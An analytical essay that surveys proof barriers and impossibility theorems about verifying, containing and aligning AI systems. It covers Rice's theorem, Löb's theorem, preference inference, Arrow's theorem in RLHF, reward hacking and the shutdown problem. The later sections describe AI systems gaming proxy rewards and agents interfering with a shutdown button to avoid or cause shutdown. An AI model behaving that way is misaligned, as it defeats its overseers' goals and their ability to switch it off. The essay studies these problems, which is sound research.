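On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". His main reason was the lower bound for matrix multiplication, because he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

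Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP is *true* had hardly changed. He had written the day before that it fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and rose to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. How likely a statement is to be true is a separate question from how close a proof is, and the events of the autumn affected the two very differently.

Eight days later, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he too believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He compared setting language models to work on the problem to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon". He sees no good approach to ruling out every efficient algorithm, and he says we do not even understand why neural networks are so powerful.

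A reader named Patrick objected that AI systems may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people could not solve the problem in centuries either. Patrick cited the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. A proof had to rule out every possible denser arrangement, which must once have seemed hopeless, but mathematicians eventually proved the conjecture using methods that did not exist in Kepler's time.

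Neither forecaster appeals to the barriers, although Fortnow has worked on oracles since the 1980s and Aaronson helped discover algebrization. Aaronson extrapolates from recent successes, while Fortnow points to the lack of a plan. Both have been surprised before. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs within five years, and says he has given up predicting what they will prove next. He makes one exception, because he still believes P versus NP needs techniques that AI will not find on its own. Gasarch predicted in 2006 that someone would prove the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. In January 2026 he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years.

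Aaronson's evidence is weaker than it first appears. The lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the permanent both concern algebraic computation, so Fortnow's warning about VP ≠ VNP, that Boolean circuits may be much more powerful, applies equally to the matrix multiplication bound. The most dramatic lower bounds of 2026 were also for algebraic circuits, where there is much less evidence for a natural proofs barrier than there is for Boolean circuits. For general Boolean circuits, researchers proved a superlinear bound in the autumn, but nothing close to a superpolynomial one.

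We would expect this pattern if barriers track difficulty. It would also appear if algebraic problems are easier, which is why researchers regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

### Few cases, and not a fair sample

Half a dozen cases are too few to establish how reliable barriers are as predictors, especially since some of the cases are closely related. The proofs about matrix multiplication and the permanent appeared within two days of each other, and both problems belong to algebraic complexity.

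The cases are also unrepresentative. Researchers look for barriers when they have failed for years to solve an important problem, so problems with barriers would tend to stay open longer even if the barriers had no predictive value. People also remember the dramatic cases, in which a proof got past a barrier or a confident belief turned out to be wrong, and overlook those in which a barrier saved researchers from wasting years on a hopeless method.

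A better test would take all of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried, whether or not the model solved them, and compare the ones with known barriers to ones without, matched for age and prominence. It would also separate limits on one method, such as the 2015 limit for matrix multiplication, from barriers that cover most of a field's techniques. For the limits on the laser method and on missing blocks, it took about a decade for a different method to avoid each one. The relativization barrier for P versus NP is 51 years old, and the question is still open even though researchers have known since 1990 that non-relativizing techniques exist.

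## Undecidability theorems about checking and trusting AI systems

A barrier limits a family of proof techniques. The impossibility theorems about AI alignment instead limit AI systems themselves, or the algorithms that might check them. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collect 44 results from several fields and sort them into five kinds. Here is an example of each:

| Kind | What it limits | Example |
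|---|---|---|
| Deduction | What an algorithm or formal system can establish with certainty | No algorithm recognizes every harmful program |
| Indistinguishability | What data can reveal when different causes produce the same data | Behaviour alone does not separate a person's preferences from their way of planning |
| Induction | What finite experience can teach | Without further assumptions, a learner cannot correct a corrupted reward signal |
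| Tradeoffs | Meeting several requirements at once | No voting rule has all of Kenneth Arrow's desirable properties |
| Intractability | What limited time and memory allow | Nobody can test a large neural network on every input |

Deduction and intractability matter most for checking an AI system. Indistinguishability and induction matter most for teaching it what people want, and tradeoffs matter most for deciding what it should aim at.

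The list mixes theorems with weaker claims. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several entries as unproved, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of success becomes unreliable once people target it. They also point out that Yampolskiy's own argument that people cannot control a superior intelligence would apply equally to controlling other people, or oneself. They conclude that the results about deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. Whether that conclusion is right depends on what those results cover.

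### Why no algorithm recognizes every harmful program

Take a specific harmful act, such as erasing a hospital's patient records. Suppose an algorithm called Check could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input would ever erase the records. We could then use Check to find out whether any machine T halts on any input I:

1. Write a program W that simulates T on I, using only its own memory, and then erases the records.
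2. Give the text of W to Check, without running W.
3. If Check answers yes, T halts on I. If it answers no, T runs forever.

This works because W reaches its second instruction exactly when the simulation ends, and the simulation has no access to the records. But Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem, so Check cannot exist.

Turing's proof is a diagonalization. If some algorithm solved the halting problem, we could write a program that reads another program's code, determines whether that program halts when given its own code, and does the opposite. When given its own code, our program would halt if and only if it did not halt.

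In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result to every property of the function a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. Given T and I, we can write a program that simulates T on I and then behaves like Q. If T halts, the new program computes the same function as Q and so has the property. Otherwise it never outputs anything and lacks the property. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

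If the silent program has the property, as it does for "never outputs anything harmful", the same argument works with a Q that lacks the property.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

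### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the reduction to a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy must decide whether a program R will harm humans when run on D, the state of the world. Their version of W simulates T on I and then runs a procedure called HarmHumans, so it harms humans only if T halts on I. An algorithm that could decide harm for every R and D would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

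A superintelligence, however, would be one particular program, so Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any Turing machine given to it as input and that its programming language includes HarmHumans. It could then run W for any T and I. Therefore, even for this one program, no algorithm can decide which inputs lead to harm.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* concludes, in its 2021 version, that total containment is impossible in principle. The abstract of the 2016 preprint doesn't include the word "total". The 2021 version adds that approximate methods can help, but at best they leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

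The argument depends heavily on the assumption about HarmHumans. A web browser can run any program that a page sends it, and no algorithm can decide which of these programs will halt. Engineers can still stop the programs from erasing the user's files by denying them access. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But even when a system can compute anything, we can restrict its actions without predicting its computations. Such restrictions help less when the system's output is advice or code that people will act on.

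The definition of "containable" is also demanding, because the control strategy has to allow every harmless action. A checker that is allowed to reject harmless programs can avoid ever approving a harmful one. Many compilers similarly reject any program whose data types they cannot verify, including some that would have run correctly. Rice's theorem implies that a checker that never approves a harmful program must sometimes reject a harmless one.

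### The busy beaver comparison

To illustrate how hard containment would be, Alfonseca and colleagues discussed *busy beavers*, the machines with a given number of states that write the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. In 2021 researchers had identified busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligence would be even harder.

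An online collaboration has since settled the five-state case. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof, checked by the program Coq, that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The collaborators used algorithms that can each decide a large family of machines, and wrote individual proofs for the remaining 13. One of the 13 enters an infinite loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. No computer could simulate that many steps, so the collaborators had to prove that the machine never halts without running it that far, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues had assumed that a harm checker must simulate the program it is checking.

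Small programs can be extremely hard to check. A 25-state Turing machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A 744-state machine halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Another, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove that it does.

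### Choosing a system that can be checked

Designers don't have to build AI systems out of machines like these. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but argue that designers should start from a finite set of components with a proved property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it, rather than start from an arbitrary system and try to check it afterwards. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

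Their main example is halting. A feed-forward neural network performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks. If the input has L bits, we can in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs. A *judge*, a program that encodes human values, then decides whether each output is acceptable. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is impractical because there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, for instance, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 fragments.

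The limit on input length is essential. Consider a program that reads a number n, simulates T on I for n steps, and erases the patient records if T has halted by then. The program halts on every input, but it erases the records on some input if and only if T halts on I. Safety is therefore undecidable even for programs that halt on every input.

Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method: run the judge on each output as the system produces it, and return a harmless default if the judge rejects the output. Every output then passes the judge, however the network works and however long its inputs are, as long as the network and the judge both halt. Melo and colleagues don't address how to write the judge, which is the difficult part and may be most of the alignment problem for present systems.

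AI agents call a model repeatedly, in a loop that may never end. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps prevents endless loops. The judge then has to assess whole sequences of actions, because individually acceptable actions can add up to something harmful.

Melo and colleagues suggest that the agent's objective could also include a growing penalty for time, such as

U = R(s) − α · e^(βt),

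where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and t is the time taken. If R never exceeds 100, α = 1 and β = 0.1, the penalty outweighs any possible reward from step 47 onwards. But this stops the agent only if it really does maximize U, and whether a system pursues its intended objective is the question that checking was supposed to answer. A counter works whatever the agent's objective is.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting designers to finite, halting systems only moves the difficulty. Checking one such system can be PSPACE-hard. And by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no algorithm can decide which statements of first-order logic are true in every finite structure, so none can decide every claim that a system is safe on all possible finite hardware. (He also infers from P ≠ PSPACE that some checks take exponential time, but P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial time.)

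These results again concern all systems or the worst case. Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that one particular system is safe on all hardware.

### What software verification has achieved

This approach has worked for conventional software. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. The proof implies, for example, that the kernel never enters an infinite loop and never writes past the end of an array. C is Turing-complete, so no algorithm can check every C program, but they could still verify one that they had designed for the purpose.

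The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000. Verifying the kernel took roughly 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, compared with about two for designing and writing it. To keep the proof manageable, the designers avoided some features of C, such as calling functions through pointers.

Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, addresses the first assumption with a Coq proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that years of testing C compilers with random programs had revealed bugs in every compiler, but none in the verified part of CompCert that made it produce wrong code. Programs compiled with CompCert run somewhat more slowly than those from compilers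 that optimize more aggressively.

So deduction can give guarantees about particular programs, contrary to Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion. But these guarantees hold only if the specification is right and the assumptions about the hardware are true.

### Does this carry over to neural networks?

A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers set by training, often billions of them, rather than on code written with a proof in mind. A standard network with inputs of fixed length always halts, so the main obstacle to verifying it is the amount of computation required, not undecidability. The theory of NP-completeness applies directly to this problem.

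Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a 3-SAT clause, and we can replace x by 1 − x to negate a variable. If a network computes every clause of a formula and adds up the results, its output can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used this idea, with an extra component to handle inputs between 0 and 1, to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a simple condition.

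Realistic cases can be easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Reluplex proved that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It also found inputs for which networks violated some other requirements.

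Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they typically prove only that small changes to one image do not alter how a network classifies it. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues studied very small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to find the largest of a few numbers. They proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy across all possible inputs without testing every one. To make the proofs shorter, they had to understand how the networks worked, and shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds.

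These results are a long way from a proof that a language model is aligned. The requirement for the aircraft networks is an inequality between a few numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula that defines harmful advice. Existing verification methods are better suited to the software around a model, such as the code that limits which files it can open or stops it after a fixed number of steps.

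### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about a system may no longer apply once the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a function Φ that maps each program to its successor. He proves that for certain choices of Φ, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor both have a given safety property or both lack it. He concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will remain safe.

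His own example shows that this conclusion does not follow. There, the property is halting on every input, and Φ produces a successor that can halt only on input 0. No successor has the property, so a system known to have it will always lose it. The question is undecidable only when we do not know whether the present system is safe.

A corrected version is easy to prove. If a program can carry arbitrary code for its successor, its present behaviour reveals nothing about that code, and Rice's theorem applies to the successor. A designer could let the system adopt only successors that it can prove safe, but a different theorem limits this approach.

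### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why proof seems suited to self-modification. If each change carries an independent risk of catastrophic error, the risks accumulate. At 1 in 10,000 per change, a system that modified itself 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one such error. Proofs do not add a new risk at each step, provided the axioms are true.

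The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". The theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can establish that its proofs of φ are trustworthy only if it can already prove φ.

The proof assumes that T proves □φ → φ. It uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if T proves this sentence, then φ is true".

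1. If T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ → φ. T can also check its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ, and therefore φ. All this reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves □ψ → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. T can check this proof, so it proves □ψ. By step 2, it then proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction, the theorem implies that T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

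Now suppose an agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but can search for longer proofs. The agent cannot predict the successor's actions, but it knows the successor will act only after finding such a proof.

To approve the successor, the agent must infer "action b achieves the goal" from "T proves that action b achieves the goal", for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T allows this inference only for actions that T can prove will achieve the goal. The agent would have to find those proofs itself, which is the work the successor was supposed to save it. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the *Löbian obstacle*.

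An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations the agent uses T and can't approve any more successors this way. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although self-improvement is supposed to make agents more capable.

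Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but regarded them as only partial solutions. They left open how an agent should judge its successors when it reasons with probabilities or has limited computing power.

Some readers doubted that the problem was relevant. One argued that AI could be designed in so many ways that a result about one design was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky compared the work to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a practical chess program, but someone who could not give the description would not understand the game. The analogy is a good reason to study the simple case, but it does not show that real systems will face the obstacle, which arises only if an agent insists on proofs in its own formal system. People routinely rely on software and on each other without such proofs.

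### Replacing proof with probability

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) explains the idea using a stock market. A share in a statement φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50% on day n, traders can buy or sell shares in φ for 50 cents that day.

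The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. Suppose a share in φ and a share in "not φ" together always cost 90 cents. One of them must be worth $1, so a trader could keep buying pairs and gain 10 cents on each. A logical inductor's prices for the two must therefore eventually add up to about $1.

The same criterion leads a logical inductor to trust its own future reasoning. Conditional on its probability for φ being above 90% on some later day, its current probability for φ is about 90% or more. It also becomes almost certain that no proof in T up to some enormous length reaches a contradiction, long before it could check all those proofs.

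None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, because a logical inductor only has to expect its later beliefs to be about as reliable as their probabilities suggest. It doesn't have to prove that everything it will believe is true.

The theorems describe what happens in the long run without specifying how long the reasoner needs, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. They also concern the reasoner's beliefs, whereas an agent deciding whether to build a successor needs to know whether the successor's actions will serve its goals, and the successor may reason differently. Garrabrant and colleagues call their work "a first step" towards models of agents that reason about themselves. Even if the method extended to actions, it would lack some of the assurance of proof, because approximate trust allows a small risk of error at each self-modification, and these risks can accumulate.

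## Theorems that desirable properties of aligned systems conflict

Verifying a system is useful only if someone can say what the system should do. Several impossibility theorems concern this earlier step. They show that properties almost anyone would want are incompatible, so it matters which one can be given up and what the consequences would be.

### Behaviour does not reveal preferences

One way to tell a machine what people want is to let it watch them. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine observes what a person does and tries to infer their reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer the mistakes as well as the goals.

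Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function. The *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that fixes an action for each situation, so p contains all the person's rationality and biases. They assume the machine has the person's exact policy p(R), but not p or R separately, so a lack of data cannot explain a failure to infer R.

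Suppose Ann can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. At least three different pairs fit her behaviour:

| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Picks tea, whatever the rewards |

A machine that accepts the first description will bring Ann tea, and one that accepts the second will bring her coffee. Watching her for longer won't show which description is right, because all three predict that she will take tea every time. The same construction works for any policy. Every reward function fits every policy, since the planner might ignore the rewards.

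A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that, because of this ignorance, any strategy the machine uses will lose at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the machine can lose 2 by bringing Ann the wrong drink. A machine that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss.

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given a program for any pair that fits Ann's behaviour, a few extra lines produce the three pairs in the table:

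1. Apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy.
2. For the rational pair, give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to the others, and add a planner that picks the highest reward.
3. For the anti-rational pair, reverse the sign of the rewards and pick the lowest.
4. For the pair with no preferences, set all rewards to 0 and add a planner that always returns the policy.

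All three are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing signs also works on the true pair, (p, R). If −p is the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then applies p, then (−p, −R) fits the same behaviour and is about as simple, but has the opposite goals.

Two hypotheses that are about equally simple can still have very different prior probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program, so a difference of 20 bits would give the shorter of these opposites about a million times the weight of the other. But which one is shorter depends on the programming language, and we cannot infer from Ann's behaviour which language to use.

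The true pair is probably far more complex than the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the order of the questions can change a person's answer. Describing someone's behaviour does not settle these disagreements. If the argument is right, a preference for simplicity leads the machine towards a wrong answer, even if the measure of simplicity counts a program's running time as well as its length.

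The obvious concession is to assume something about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*, and point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want. Assuming that people are usually closer to rational than to anti-rational is enough to rule out that Ann hates tea. Harder cases need more controversial assumptions. Someone who keeps buying cigarettes while saying they want to stop smoking may prefer to smoke, or may prefer to stop but fail to act on that preference. Which conclusion we draw depends on the assumption we make.

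Another option is to examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could inspect it to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Rice's theorem does not rule this out for one particular program, but we would have to know that a variable, or a pattern of activity in a brain, means what it appears to mean.

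### Many people, one reward function

Even if we knew what each person wanted, a system with many users would have to combine their preferences. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any collection of individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He asked for three properties:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
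- **No dictator:** there is no person whose preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule has all three. Majority voting shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Majority voting satisfies the three conditions, but here it produces a *Condorcet cycle* instead of a ranking.

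The same problem arises when companies train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a *reward model* that gives each response y a score r(y). They usually assume that the chance of someone preferring y to z is

e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z)).

They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The scores rank the responses, so the reward model acts as a group ranking. Matching the majorities in the example would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

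Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. This holds whatever formula relates scores to preferences.

With three responses, cycles are fairly rare. Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce one. When three voters rank the responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. But the chance of a cycle grows quickly with the number of responses, n. If at least three people rank the responses at random, the chance is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

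Purely random rankings are unrealistic. The *Luce model* instead gives each response a positive weight, so some responses can be more popular than others. Each person builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The result still holds as long as all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds as n grows.

This does not show that reward models are usually bad. A single cycle among three terrible responses prevents a perfect match, but it does no harm if the system never gives those responses. Real preferences also have structure that the Luce model lacks. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur if the options lie along a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each voter likes options less the further they are from their favourite. A rule could therefore have Arrow's three properties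 if it did not have to work for every collection of rankings.

A second result, about the best response, is more troubling. With m voters and n responses, the probability that one response beats every other by a majority is about n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. This is 1/√n for three voters and close to 1/n for many voters, so when there are many responses, there is usually no majority favourite for a reward model to find.

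*Nash learning from human feedback*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, gives up the group ranking. It models the probability 𝒫 that people prefer one response to another and looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π of min over π′ of 𝒫(π ≻ π′).

In the three-voter example, the solution gives each response with probability 1/3. If an opponent always answers A, voters prefer the mixture's response with probability 1/2 when it is A, 1/3 when it is B and 2/3 when it is C. The average is 1/2. The same is true against B and C, so no opponent can beat the mixture.

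If one response does beat all the others, the method always chooses it, whereas a reward model may not. Suppose that two of five people rank the responses A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. If each first place earns two points and each second place one, A gets 7 points, C gets 6 and B gets 2. Liu and colleagues show that a fitted reward model also puts A first, although three of the five people prefer C to A. Nash learning chooses C. (Without B, C would also win on points, so scoring by points violates independence.)

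Nash learning, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when no response beats each of the others in a majority vote. In another of their examples, a response that beats the others with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote receives all the probability. When the method mixes responses, two people who ask the same question can get different answers. That may be welcome when someone asks for an opinion, but not when a hospital asks which patient to treat first. The analysis also leaves out the penalty that developers normally impose for moving too far from the original model.

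### A proxy reward that nobody can game

Designers rarely manage to write down exactly what they want, so they train systems on a proxy. In one well-known case, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. *Reward hacking* is when a system does better on the proxy but worse on the true goal, as this one did.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy rules this out completely. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π according to two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

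J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and improving a policy by one measure can never make it worse by the other.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it. When this proxy rises, the robot at worst gives up the kitchen for another room, which leaves the true total unchanged. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher under it than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

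Now suppose the robot cleans each room with some probability. If it cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, the proxy rises by 0.1 and the true reward falls by 0.1, so the proxy that seemed safe is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is true in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if

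- one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or
- they are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

Summaries of the theorem often mention only the trivial case. In the other case, the proxy ranks every policy correctly, but this does not help a designer much because such a proxy is as hard to write down as the true reward.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. If F(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less, then

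J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a).

Stochastic policies allow small changes to these counts in every direction that the environment permits. Some small change therefore raises one such sum and lowers another, unless the two sums increase in exactly the same direction or one of them never changes.

The same argument applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction. Considering only policies that are nearly deterministic, or nearly optimal according to the proxy, therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the robot cleans the attic 99% of the time and always cleans the other two rooms. It scores 1.99 on the proxy and 2.99 on the true measure. If it instead always cleans the attic but stops cleaning the kitchen, the proxy rises to 2 and the true reward falls to 2.

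By contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment is one such set. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are tied and any further change would reverse their order.

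This construction starts from the true reward, which the designer does not know. Suppose the attic is worth 1 and the bedroom 1.5, and a deterministic robot gets the same proxy reward for each room. If the kitchen is worth 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it rewards the attic and bedroom together more than the kitchen alone, even though they are worth less. A designer who is unsure whether the kitchen is worth 2 or 3 cannot tell whether the proxy is hackable. Restricting the policies also helps little with language models, which sample their words at random.

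It is easier to give up the demand that hacking be impossible for every pair of policies. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, their definition counts cases that hardly matter, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot would do a lot of good by solving climate change, which its proxy would not reward, but it will not discover how while learning to wash dishes.

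*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) therefore proposed a weaker definition that compares the trained system with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy is the cleaning robot's previous version, and a new version cleans only the attic and bedroom, earning a true reward of 2. The new version is hacking if the previous one earned 2.5 on average, but not if it earned 1.5.

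This weaker requirement is achievable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for correcting a proxy and proves that it rules out hacking by this definition. But the guarantee is only as good as the base policy. "No worse than a typical driver" is a useful standard, but nobody has a comparable base policy for tasks that people cannot do.

### Agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown

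If a system's goals may be wrong, people will want to be able to turn it off. The *shutdown problem*, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proved three theorems about why this is hard.

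Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can also interfere, reducing the chance to 10% or raising it to 90%. Thornley's first theorem assumes that the agent

- ranks two options in the same way whatever else is available,
- thinks at least one step ahead,
- cares about what happens to the button but not about whether it interfered,
- does not mind moving probability between outcomes that it considers equally good,
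- has transitive preferences, and
- prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

Such an agent reduces the chance to 10% if it would rather keep running and raises it to 90% if it would rather be off. We can hope it will leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

The second theorem shows that this will be rare if the agent's preferences are *complete*. For any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or considers them exactly equal, in which case the slightest improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. For example, an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

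The third theorem concerns agents that will accept a loss now for a later gain. Here ⟨5, 5⟩ means discovering five facts at each of two steps, and ⟨5, off⟩ means discovering five and then shutting down. If an agent prefers ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨5, off⟩ and is patient enough to prefer ⟨4, 7⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, then by transitivity it prefers ⟨4, 7⟩ to ⟨5, off⟩, so it would give up a fact now to keep the shutdown button unpressed. If it instead prefers ⟨5, off⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, and ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨6, 3⟩, it would give up a fact now to be shut down. In both cases, the more patient the agent is, the more facts it will give up.

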